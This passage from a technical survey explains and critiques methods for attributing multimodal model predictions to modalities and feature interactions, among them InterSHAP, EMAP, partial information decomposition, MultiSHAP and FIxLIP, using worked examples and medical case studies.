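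The questions may explain much of the low audio share. Morais and Fuentes cite earlier work in which language models without audio did as well on this benchmark as models with audio. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead, its audio share rose to 0.73.

They also tried a shorter prompt without a worked example, and Qwen-Audio's share fell slightly, to 0.21. This comparison is hard to interpret because fewer text tokens also mean fewer and longer audio windows. Morais and Fuentes warn that the windows may be too short to contain anything a listener would recognise.

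### Hiding one piece at a time

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, use a simpler method for medical models. They hide one image patch, one word or one table entry, run the model, put the piece back and go on to the next. Let d(i, l) be the change in output when piece l of modality i is hidden. It is the sum of the absolute changes over all the model's outputs, averaged over the test samples. Then:

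Share of modality i: m(i) = sum of d(i, l) over its pieces / sum of d over all pieces of all modalities

Share of piece l within modality i: w(i, l) = d(i, l) / sum of d(i, l) over the pieces of modality i

Share of piece l in the whole prediction: m(i) × w(i, l)

The multiplication cancels the sum for the modality, so the last line is the change from one piece divided by the sum of all the changes. The scores for patches, words and table entries are therefore on the same scale and sum to 1.

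In the pneumonia example, hiding "cough" changes the output by 3.5, hiding the lung patch changes it by 2.5, and hiding either of the other two features changes it by 0.5. These changes sum to 7. The text accounts for 4 of the 7, or 57.1%, and the image accounts for the other 42.9%. The lung patch makes up 83.3% of the image's share, or 35.7% of the total. As with the removal scores for whole modalities, the interaction counts twice, and redundant pieces can score zero. Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model interactions between modalities.

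The method takes little compute. Their eye model had 240 image patches and seven table entries, so each patient took 248 runs, with no random sampling. Patch size is harder to choose. If each patch were a single pixel, hiding one would hardly affect any model, and the image would seem unimportant. For three-dimensional scans of the head and neck, Gapp and colleagues used only eight large blocks because smaller ones did not cover enough of the tumour. They have no general rule for choosing the size, and a modality's share can depend on the number of pieces.

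They tested eight fused models on three tasks. The first was to detect 14 chest findings, including "no finding", from an X-ray and a written report. The second was to detect eye diseases from a photograph of the retina and a table of patient data. The third was to predict the time to relapse in head and neck cancer from a table and a tumour outline taken from a CT scan. Each model combined an image network, either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a ViT (a vision transformer), with a network for the other modality, either the language model LLaMA II or an MLP (a plain neural network).

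The last three columns of the table compare the fused model with models trained on one modality. The figures are AUROC for the chest and eye tasks and, for cancer, the c-index, which is the chance that the model ranks two patients' outcomes in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both metrics.

| Task | Fused model | Image share : text or table share | Fused score | Image only | Text or table only |
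|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | ViT + LLaMA II | 13 : 87 | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest | ResNet + LLaMA II | 18 : 82 | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest | ResNet + MLP | 59 : 41 | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest | ViT + MLP | 2 : 98 | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Eye | ResNet + MLP | 92 : 8 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Eye | ViT + MLP | 67 : 33 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Cancer | ResNet + MLP | 65 : 35 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
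| Cancer | ViT + MLP | 0 : 100 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

The two eye models used the same data, but the table's share was 8% in the model built on the ResNet and 33% in the one built on the ViT. The ViT did much worse than the ResNet on the photographs, which may be why the model built on it relied more on the table.

The 92 : 8 model's heavy reliance on the photograph is sensible, because the photograph alone scored 0.899 and the table alone 0.669, though Gapp and colleagues say the model tends towards collapse. The cancer model with a 0 : 100 split is more worrying. It relied entirely on the table, although an image-only model with the same kind of image network did better than a table-only model. The cancer model's score of 0.605 was also closer to the table-only score than to the image-only score. The test set had only 89 patients, so the differences in score are uncertain, but the zero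 image share doesn't depend on those scores.

Gapp and colleagues observe that the modality with the larger share also tends to do better alone, as it does in six of the eight models. The exceptions are the collapsed cancer model and the chest model that combined a ResNet with an MLP, which had an image share of 59% although text alone did far better. These two models also fell furthest below the better of their single-modality counterparts. With only eight models, this could be chance. Still, if a fused model relies mainly on the modality that does worse alone, a developer could take that as a warning that something may have gone wrong in training.

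The common scale also lets readers compare individual features across models. Age was the most important table entry in both eye models, with 28.9% of the table's share in the ResNet version and 24.5% in the ViT version. Multiplying these figures by the table's share of the total shows that age accounts for 2.4% of the ResNet model's total and 8.1% of the ViT model's. Even 2.4% is more than the average image patch's share in the ResNet model, where 240 patches together account for 92%, or about 0.4% each on average.

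Adding up the changes over all outputs can hide the reason for a particular diagnosis. One chest model correctly detected a support device, such as a tube or catheter, on an X-ray. Of all the words in the report, "catheter" had the largest effect on the support-device output but the smallest average effect over all 14 outputs. The words "no" and "acute" had the largest average effects. A clinician who wants to know why the model reported a device needs to see the change in that output alone.

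### Sums in clinical studies

Several clinical studies calculate SHAP values and sum them by modality. Readers can learn different things from these sums depending on whether the researchers scored the original inputs or the vectors the network computes from them.

In *Development and evaluation of a multimodal feature-based predictive model*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a model that predicts how badly radiotherapy will inflame the mouth of a patient with cancer of the upper throat. They averaged the absolute SHAP value of each named feature over the patients, summed the averages within each modality, and divided each sum by the total for all modalities. Radiation dose features accounted for 53.5% of the total, texture measurements from the CT scan for 46.5%, and clinical data such as age, smoking and cancer stage for 0.0%.

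The zero means only that this model, trained on 108 patients, did not use the clinical data, so smoking or stage may still be relevant. The results for individual features are easy to check. The top features included D45, the minimum dose that 45% of the oral cavity receives, and V40, the percentage of it that receives at least 40 gray. Li and colleagues compared these with the dose limits that radiotherapists already use and found that they agreed.

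Verma, Magazzù and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-attention enables deep learning on limited omics-imaging-clinical data*, trained two models to predict lung cancer survival from CT images, the activity of 11,175 genes and clinical data from 130 patients. One model takes the images and gene activity directly. The other takes them after two separate networks, one for each, have compressed them into short vectors of latent features, which are unnamed numbers that the networks have learned.

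| What SHAP scored | Images | Genes | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Latent features, plus clinical data | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The genes' share is nearly twice as high in the first row as in the second. The rows come from different models, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to the models and how much to scoring latent features. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither images nor genes overshadowed the other, which fits both rows. Clinical data had the largest share in both, although a model with clinical data alone reached a c-index of only 0.55. The top clinical feature was whether the cancer had come back, which a doctor would not know at diagnosis.

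The first model's SHAP values belong to genes. Nine of its top 40 genes, including *TP53*, *EGFR* and *KRAS*, were part of a known lung cancer pathway. The second model's SHAP values belong to latent features, so Verma and colleagues had to pass them back through the decoders, the parts of the compression networks that reconstruct genes and images. This produces a ranking of genes, but the decoders learned to turn latent features into gene activity, not to convert importance scores. The decoded scores therefore lose the properties that were the reason for using Shapley values, since they need not sum to the prediction and a gene with no influence on the model need not score zero.

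In *APOEFormer*, Nguyen, Woods and colleagues (2026) predict whether a person carries APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, from brain scans, blood tests, gut bacteria and other data. The encoder for each modality produces an embedding, another vector of unnamed numbers. Nguyen and colleagues did not try to decode the embeddings. They applied KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, directly to them, replacing the numbers left out of each coalition with zeros. They then averaged the absolute Shapley values over patients and over the numbers in each embedding. Blood metabolites scored highest at 0.449, followed by routine blood tests at 0.357, gut bacteria at 0.346 and markers of inflammation at 0.339.

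These are averages rather than shares, so they don't sum to 1, and an embedding doesn't score higher just for being longer. Each embedding comes from one modality, so its score can still be attributed to that modality. But 0.449 can't be divided among the metabolites. To find out which ones mattered, Nguyen and colleagues separately set one metabolite at a time to zero and measured the change in the prediction, and creatinine ranked first. Its score is in different units and comes from a different kind of removal, so we can't tell what fraction of the 0.449 is due to creatinine, or whether creatinine matters more than a particular brain region.

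The ranking of the modalities is also based on very little data. The study had 23 participants, and each test set contained four. On average the model was right 75% of the time. A model that received only gut bacteria data was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing on these balanced test sets, yet gut bacteria had the third-highest SHAP score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the bacteria data complement the other data. The model may equally have learned a chance pattern, because SHAP values measure how much a model uses a feature, whether or not the feature makes it more accurate.

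Even the score for a whole modality becomes doubtful if researchers apply SHAP after the modalities have mixed. In *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, Prity, Nahin and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to score the 128 latent features that an autism diagnosis model computes from brain connectivity and behavioural data together. They assigned each latent feature to the modality it was mainly associated with, judging by the gradients of the decoders that reconstruct the inputs, and then totalled the scores for each modality. A latent feature assigned to brain connectivity may still depend partly on behaviour, but its whole score counts towards brain connectivity. Prity and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for the original behavioural features and attention scores for the brain regions, and compared both with the latent scores. These values describe named features, but SHAP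 values and attention scores have no common unit, so the two lists can't be merged into one ranking.

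## Separating each modality's own effect from interactions

Modality shares divide the whole output among the modalities, including the part that depends on having both. In the pneumonia example, adding the image alone to the replacement inputs raises the log-odds by 1, and adding the text alone raises them by 2. These are the main effects. The interaction adds another 1 when both are present. The Shapley values split this interaction equally, giving 1.5 for the image and 2.5 for the text. A model in which the image always adds 1.5 and the text always adds 2.5 would have the same Shapley values, so readers can't tell from these values whether the modalities interact.

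These two models need different explanations. If the effects of the image and text on the prediction add up, a clinician can look at patch scores and word scores separately without missing anything. If they interact, separate scores leave out how the X-ray changes the effect of the note.

### EMAP: the closest additive model

Hessel and Lee introduced a test called empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP) in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020). It compares a model's accuracy with that of the closest additive model, which scores the text and image separately and adds the two scores.

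Let f(tᵢ, vⱼ) be the original model's score for text i with image j. For each real pair in a test set of N pairs:

EMAP(tᵢ, vᵢ) = average over j of f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + average over j of f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − average of f over all N² combinations

The first average is taken over every image with the text fixed, and the second over every text with the image fixed. Both include the model's overall average score, so the formula subtracts it once. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but the algorithm and the proof subtract.) Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the model, in squared error, over all N² combinations. For large test sets, they use random samples of 500 pairs, each of which already requires 250,000 model runs.

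Their worked example has three pairs and a yes/no label, where a positive score means yes. The real pairs are on the diagonal:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first pair's score changes from −1.3 to −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8. The other two change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. The scores contain interactions, but all three keep their sign, so the labels and the accuracy stay the same. EMAP therefore detects only interactions large enough to change the model's answers.

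The test is most useful when a flexible model beats a simple one, because the improvement may not come from interactions between modalities. On one set of tweets, a linear model predicted sentiment with 76.1% accuracy, and a model that can multiply features reached 80.9%. The second model still reached 80.7% after its interactions between text and image were removed. Nearly all of its advantage must have come from elsewhere, such as combinations of features within the text.

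Hessel and Lee tested seven tasks based on social media posts, and removing interactions made almost no difference on six. On the seventh, which asks how a tweet's image relates to its text, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) fell from 53.4 to 51.0. The drops were much larger on two question-answering datasets whose designers made sure the question alone would not be enough. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQAv2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA.

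These results are for models from 2020, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, they didn't show that interactions are unnecessary for the six tasks. A model that fails to learn a useful interaction loses no performance under EMAP, and Hessel and Lee suggest that models may need much more data to learn such interactions.

### InterSHAP: a share for the interaction

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, look for interactions in the output rather than in the accuracy, so their score, InterSHAP, needs no labels. It uses the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs. For modalities i and j out of M:

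φᵢⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j. The last bracket measures how much more i and j add together than they add separately when the model already has S. The results go into a matrix in which each pair appears twice, as φᵢⱼ and φⱼᵢ, which is why the formula divides by 2. The diagonal entry φᵢᵢ is modality i's Shapley value minus the other entries in its row. For the pneumonia example the matrix is:

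| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 0.5 |
| Text | 0.5 | 2 |

The entries sum to 4, the full change in log-odds. InterSHAP divides the sum of the absolute off-diagonal values by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives 1/4, or 25%. The image's own effect accounts for 25% and the text's for 50%.

Like removal scores, the interaction depends on the unit of output. In probabilities, which Wenderoth and colleagues use, the image alone adds 23 percentage points and the text alone adds 38, but together they add only 48. The interaction is now −13 points, and InterSHAP is 17.5%. The same four runs of the model gave a positive interaction on the other scale. The sign changes because a probability has little room left to rise as it nears 100%.

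The ratio can be extended from single patients to a dataset in two ways. The global version averages each matrix entry over all samples, takes absolute values and then calculates the ratio. The local version calculates the ratio for each sample, and those ratios can then be averaged. Suppose a second patient has the same main effects as the first, 1 and 2, but an interaction of −1. Each patient has a local score of 25%, but the global score is 0% because the interactions cancel when averaged.

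Wenderoth and colleagues chose this so that opposing effects cancel across the dataset instead of inflating the score. But a model that combines its inputs in opposite ways for different patients can then look additive. Main effects can also cancel, which shrinks the denominator and raises the global score.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^M sets of modalities, which for ten modalities means 1,024 runs per sample. (Wenderoth and colleagues give the complexity as the number of samples to the power M, which is far too high.) The number of features within a modality doesn't affect the number of runs, because the method replaces whole modalities. For the same reason, the method can't identify which patch interacts with which word. *MultiSHAP* (2025) addresses this with an interaction score for each patch-word pair.

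### Tests with known answers

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data based on XOR, a rule that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Neither of two inputs is any use without the other. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, with about 100 features per modality. They first applied InterSHAP to the rule itself. It gave 0.0% when one modality held all the information and 99.7% when both were necessary. They then trained small neural networks on the data:

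| Where the information is | Two modalities | Three modalities | Four modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Only in the combination | 98.0% | 88.8% | 64.1% |
| Repeated in every modality | 38.6% | 51.9% | 40.2% |
| Nowhere (random data) | 57.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The two-modality results in the first two rows are what a good measure should give. The 57.8% on random data is also correct if the network mixed the two inputs. Although there was nothing to learn, the network still computed some function of its inputs, and its predictions were fairly confident, with an average probability of about 80%. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned a useful combination, and developers should check accuracy as well.

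The fall to 64.1% with four modalities is harder to explain. Wenderoth and colleagues offer two reasons, and add that InterSHAP itself may be partly responsible. First, their rule is true only when exactly one input is 1, so with more than two inputs, any two 1s show that the answer is false, and fewer cases require every modality. Second, the networks learned the rule less well as modalities were added, with F1 scores of 94.4 for two modalities, 79.2 for three and 76.4 for four.

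InterSHAP can understate interactions even when a model depends on them entirely. Take a model with three modalities whose output is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. No modality or pair has any effect by itself, so the score should be 100%. Each of the six off-diagonal entries is 1/4, for a total of 1.5. All the entries must sum to the output of 1, so the three diagonal entries are −1/6 each. InterSHAP takes absolute values, which turns these into 0.5 of spurious "own effects" and gives a score of 1.5/2, or 75%. The same calculation for four modalities gives 67%. A score of 64.1% could therefore come from a network that relies almost entirely on interactions. The matrix also has no separate entries for interactions among three or more modalities, and scores for different numbers of modalities are not comparable.

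A global score can also hide the cases where interactions matter most. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network to identify four types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein measurements, and its InterSHAP was 1.9%. But for the rarest type, with 97 cells out of 7,132, the average predicted probability rose from 0.007 to 0.529, and 0.45 of that rise came from the interaction. Removing interactions with EMAP did not reduce accuracy, probably because so few cells were affected. The test set would have contained only about 15 cells of this type, so the exact figure is uncertain.

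Researchers have begun to use InterSHAP to check whether new training methods make models combine their inputs more. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, rewarded a model for beating the average of its single-modality predictions. On an emotion-recognition task using video and sound, its InterSHAP score rose from 5.2% to 10.3% and its accuracy from 85.1% to 86.4%. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, raised the average InterSHAP score over 15 training runs from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour-detection task. They found that test sets of 686 and 138 samples were too small for a reliable comparison.

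### Information about a target

InterSHAP and EMAP describe a model's function, that is, how the output changes when the inputs change. Partial information decomposition (PID) describes how much the modalities reveal about a target, such as the diagnosis. Its starting point is mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For two modalities, PID splits the total into four parts:

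I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Redundant information, R, is available from either modality. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information, S, appears only when both are known. Each modality alone provides its unique part plus the redundant part, so I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁ and I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂.

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so PID needs one more definition. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) keep each modality's relation to the target fixed but let the pairing between the modalities change. Among the distributions this allows, they find the one in which the two modalities together provide the least information about the target. Synergy is the information the two modalities actually provide together minus that minimum, which is the information that depends on which image goes with which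 text.

For the XOR of two coin flips, neither coin alone reveals anything about the result, so the full 1 bit of information is synergistic. For AND, which is true only if both inputs are true, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 bits are synergistic. Some information is redundant even though the coins are independent, because a 0 on either coin is enough to know that the result is false.

Real images and text have far too many possible values for an exact calculation, so Liang and colleagues either group the inputs into clusters or train neural networks to approximate the answer. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, both methods correctly identified synergy as the largest part, but their estimates of it were only 0.14 and 0.15 bits, and they also gave nonzero estimates for redundancy when there was none. The estimates are better for ranking the four parts than for measuring the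 size of each.

PID and InterSHAP can give opposite results. Suppose a lab value equals the severity of a disease plus a random error, and a second data source records the error. The error alone carries no information about the disease, but subtracting it from the lab value gives the exact severity. Under PID, everything the second source contributes is therefore synergistic. But a model that does this subtraction is additive, so its InterSHAP is 0%.

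The reverse can happen when the image and the text always record the same finding, coded 0 or 1, and the target equals that value. All the information about the target is then redundant. A model that outputs the image's value and a model that multiplies the image's value by the text's give identical answers for every real patient, so PID can't distinguish them. If InterSHAP replaces masked inputs with zeros, its score for a patient with the finding is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

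Liang and colleagues stress that PID measures properties of the data before any model is trained, but they also apply it to models by using a model's predictions as the target in place of the true labels. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) did this for 26 open models on four multiple-choice datasets, estimating each model's single-modality predictions by replacing the other modality with noise. Information unique to the image was consistently small. Synergy was high on a general visual reasoning test and on a hallucination test, which checks whether models describe objects that aren't there. It was clearly lower on medical questions and on another hallucination test, where more of the information came from the text alone.

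Xiu and colleagues conclude that the medical questions depend more on knowledge stored in the language model. The models were also 20–30% less accurate on the two low-synergy datasets, so they may just have relied on the question's wording when they couldn't interpret the image. These results describe what the predictions depend on across a whole dataset. How best to calculate PID for a single case remains an open problem, and *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes one practical method.

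Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, build the decomposition into the model itself. Their method, PIDReg, predicts a number, such as a person's age from brain scans. Two encoders turn the modalities into vectors Z₁ and Z₂, and the model combines them as:

Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + w₃(Z₁ × Z₂)

The last term multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The weights come from PID, with w₁ and w₂ as the shares of unique information and w₃ as the share of synergy. Redundant information belongs to neither modality in particular, so Ma and Yu assign it to one of them by coin flip during training. They also push the vectors and the target towards a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) so that they can calculate PID from correlations.

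They report better accuracy than six other methods on six datasets. The weights are easy to read, but they aren't shares of the output, because another network turns Z into the prediction. The Gaussian assumption also fits poorly with the product term. If the distribution were Gaussian, the best prediction would be a weighted sum of Z₁ and Z₂ with no product term. Any synergy would then be like that in the lab example, where subtraction is enough, yet w₃ would assign it to the product.

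### Nearly additive fusion in a study of brain tumours

Papers often attribute the success of fused models to interactions without measuring them. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, tested this explanation for glioma, the most common type of malignant tumour that starts in the brain. They had microscope slides, the activity of 12,778 genes and survival data for 575 patients, 67 of whom had glioblastoma, the most aggressive form. Separate encoders turned the slides and the gene activity into vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Four fusion designs combined the two vectors to predict the patient's risk.

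For each patient, Swift and colleagues ran the model on all four coalitions, replacing a missing modality with its average vector. They measured the output as the logarithm of the risk. The risk itself is an exponential of the model's raw score, so even a perfectly additive score would seem to contain interactions on that scale. The results for the 115 patients in the test set were:

| Fusion design | C-index | Slides | Genes | Interaction |
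|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors and a plain network | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied vectors | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gated (weights set for each patient) | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

Interactions account for 5% or less in every design, even the one that multiplies the two vectors. Cancellation can't explain the low share, because Swift and colleagues take absolute values for each patient before adding them up, which the original global InterSHAP does not do. If the result holds, hospitals could use simpler models, and separate explanations for slides and genes would leave out very little.

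The paper's worked example contains an error. The model outputs 0.4 from the slides alone, 0.6 from the genes alone and 1.05 from both together. The paper divides the 1.05 into 0.425 for the slides, 0.6 for the genes and 0.025 for the interaction, which makes the interaction 2.4% of the joint output. But this mixes a Shapley value (0.425) with a main effect (0.6). With main effects for both, the interaction is 0.05, or 4.8%.

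The general formula in the paper has a similar problem because it adds half the interaction to Shapley values that already include it. For the pneumonia example, it gives 0.5/(1.5 + 2.5 + 0.5), or 11%, where InterSHAP gives 25%. A model with only an interaction would score 33%, but Swift and colleagues report 99.7% on an XOR test, so their code probably uses main effects instead. If it doesn't, the interactions in the table should be roughly twice as large, but they would still be a small part of the output.

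The evidence for their other main claim, that better models have less interaction, is weak. It compares only four designs, and ranking four designs at random would produce a correlation at least as negative one time in six. The pattern also depends heavily on the plain network, which did much worse than the others but rose to 0.71 with more careful tuning. That network's interaction was 4.8% on the test set but only 1.05% in cross-validation. The test set is also smaller than the 138 samples that Wen and colleagues found too few for comparing training methods.

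The finding that interactions are small is more secure, but it applies only to these encoders and replacement inputs. When Swift and colleagues replaced inputs with zeros instead of averages, the interaction in the cross-attention model rose from 3.0% to 12.1%. The slide encoder also averaged its output over the whole slide, which may have removed local details that interact with gene activity.

Liang and colleagues had earlier applied PID to slides and genetic data from 479 patients with lower-grade glioma. They found 0.06 bits of information unique to the genetic data and almost nothing else. By contrast, slides account for about 40% of the output in the models that Swift and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible because a modality can strongly affect a model's output without revealing much about survival. The patients also differed. Liang and colleagues left out glioblastoma,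 which has distinctive features under the microscope and a much shorter survival time, so slides may be more informative when a dataset includes it.

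## Finding the image regions and words that act together

Knowing which patches and words interact matters most in matching tasks, where a model scores how well a caption fits an image. For example, the word "dog" and the patches showing a dog should raise the score only when both are present.

Scores for single features can fail to show which image regions and words act together. For a photograph of a dog and a cat with the caption "a dog and a cat", a good model's heatmap is bright over both animals, and both nouns score highly. A model that matched "dog" to the cat and "cat" to the dog could produce the same heatmap and word scores.

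### One patch and one word

InterSHAP's calculation for two modalities also works for one patch and one word. With a set S of other features already visible, the second-order difference is the score with both, minus the scores with only the patch and with only the word, plus the score with neither. Suppose a matching model gives these similarity scores for one patch of a dog and the word "dog":

| Other visible features | Neither | Patch only | Word only | Both | Difference |
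|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Another patch of the same dog | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the score rises by 0.20. The patch alone accounts for 0.02, the word alone for 0.01, and the other 0.17 requires both. In the second row, a dog matching the word is already present, so the extra patch hardly matters. A method that reports one number per pair has to average over many sets S, and the result depends on how it weights them.

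### A matrix of patches and words

*MultiSHAP* calculates this average for every pair of patch and word, which gives a matrix with one row per patch and one column per word. The models tested divide an image into 49 patches. The method hides patches by setting them to zero and hides words by replacing them with mask tokens. It needs only the model's output, so it also works on models that mix the modalities inside the network.

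The sampling procedure draws a random coalition S, calculates the difference for every pair that S leaves out, and repeats this 128 times. The algorithm as printed makes every coalition equally likely, so most samples would include about half of the features, whereas the Shapley interaction index makes every coalition size equally likely. The paper also mentions spreading the samples over coalition sizes, which can restore the Shapley weights.

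With 49 patches and a ten-word question, there are 490 patch-word pairs, and a random coalition leaves out both members of about a quarter of them. Each difference takes three more runs, so 128 coalitions require about 47,000 runs, or about 20,000 if the program reuses shared runs. The reported time was 70 seconds per sample on a laptop.

A positive entry means that the patch and word raise the score more together than separately. For a photograph of a baby with a banana, the caption "A baby holding a banana in his right hand" produced strong positive entries over the banana. A false caption about a watermelon in the left hand produced negative entries there.

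The paper's interpretation of another example is doubtful. A model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" about a white dog and a brown dog. The entries for the white dog were negative, which the paper takes to mean that the model helpfully filtered out evidence for "yes". But v here is the score for "no", so a negative entry means that the white dog and the question raised that score by less together than separately, or even lowered it. The pair may well have worked against the correct answer.

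The summary statistics are also hard to interpret. The synergy ratio is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of all absolute entries, and its average ranged from 0.515 to 0.558 across four datasets. Random errors scattered evenly around zero would give 0.5. The ratio was higher for genetic syndromes with more distinctive faces (0.61, 0.59 and 0.54 for three syndromes), but three groups would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

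### Why the minus sign is ambiguous

*MultiSHAP* describes negative entries as a sign of "conflict or redundancy". These are very different situations, as two invented cases show:

| Case | Neither | Patch only | Word only | Both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Conflict | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

When the patch and the word are redundant, they carry the same evidence, so the model loses nothing if one is missing. When they conflict, each supports the prediction alone, but together they cancel out, as when an X-ray shows a problem in the left lung and the note describes the right. A clinician would want to know about the conflict, but the matrix entry is the same in both cases.

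The four separate values distinguish redundancy from conflict. With redundancy, the joint effect equals the larger single effect, and with conflict it falls below both single effects. Subtraction discards this information, and averaging over coalitions can also mix redundancy in some coalitions with conflict in others. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies the same difference to models that control robots, and accordingly describes a negative value only as "consistent with redundancy or a suppressive interaction".

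### FIxLIP: fitting all pairs at once

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, turn the problem into a regression. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and caption, records the similarity score each time, and fits this formula to the scores:

v̂(M) = e₀ + sum of eᵢ over visible features + sum of eᵢⱼ over visible pairs

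M is the set of visible features, eᵢ is the main effect of feature i, and eᵢⱼ is the interaction between features i and j. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. Least squares finds the values that minimise the average squared error between the formula and the model's scores.

Each feature stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. The fitted eᵢⱼ is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. This index averages the second-order difference over all sets S of the other n − 2 features, and a set of k features has weight pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²⁻ᵏ. The dog example has one other feature, the second patch. With p = 0.5 the index is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.09. With p = 0.7 it is 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.058.

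The choice of p therefore changes the explanation for the same model. With a low p, most of the image is blank and most of the caption is missing, so the model receives inputs unlike its training data. A high p keeps inputs realistic, but other patches of the same object are usually visible, so each patch gets little credit. Baniecki and colleagues found that explanations computed with p = 0.7 better predicted the effect of removing up to half the input, while those computed with p = 0.3 better predicted the effect of removing more.

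A drawback of these weights is that single-feature scores need not sum to the change in output. To get such scores from its results, FIxLIP adds p times each of a feature's interactions to the feature's main effect. For the first row of the dog example, p = 0.7 gives 0.139 for the patch and 0.129 for the word, which sum to 0.268, although the output rose by only 0.20.

Independent masking also greatly reduces the method's computation for dual encoders, models such as CLIP that process image and text separately until the end. FIxLIP draws image masks and text masks separately, encodes each masked input once, and compares every masked image with every masked caption. A thousand image masks and a thousand text masks require 2,000 encoder runs and give a million similarity scores. Baniecki and colleagues chose Banzhaf over Shapley weights partly because it is unknown whether Shapley weights can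 be split into separate image and text parts.

The million scores are less informative than a million independent samples because they reuse the same masks. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the squared error is still unbiased and that its variance is at most about what it would be if each mask were used only once. They measured a speedup of more than 20 times for the model runs and about five times for the whole procedure. A model that mixes image and text inside the network would have to run every combination, so the speedup would disappear.

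### What the comparisons show

Baniecki and colleagues tested the methods on CLIP with a pointing game. They combined four photographs of different objects into one image and paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects. The interaction between a word and an image region should be positive if the region shows the object the word names, and negative if it shows another object. The score is the share of total absolute interaction that has the correct sign. The random baseline is 0.25.

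| Method | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single features, gradients) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single features) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| exCLIP (pairs, gradients) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The single-feature methods had little chance of doing well with four objects. They give a patch of the cat the same score for every word, so a positive score is right for "cat" but wrong for the other three words. The result confirms that matching image regions to words requires scoring them in pairs, but it doesn't show that these methods are bad at scoring single features.

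FIxLIP did better than exCLIP in deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore features in order of importance. These tests used the 1,000 image-caption pairs that CLIP scored highest, so they show little about mismatched captions. FIxLIP was less accurate on a model that divides images into more, smaller patches.

The interactions can reveal CLIP's mistakes. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch with "dollar" printed on it. A heatmap could show that the patch mattered, but not that CLIP had linked it to the wrong word.

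### Using gradients instead of masks

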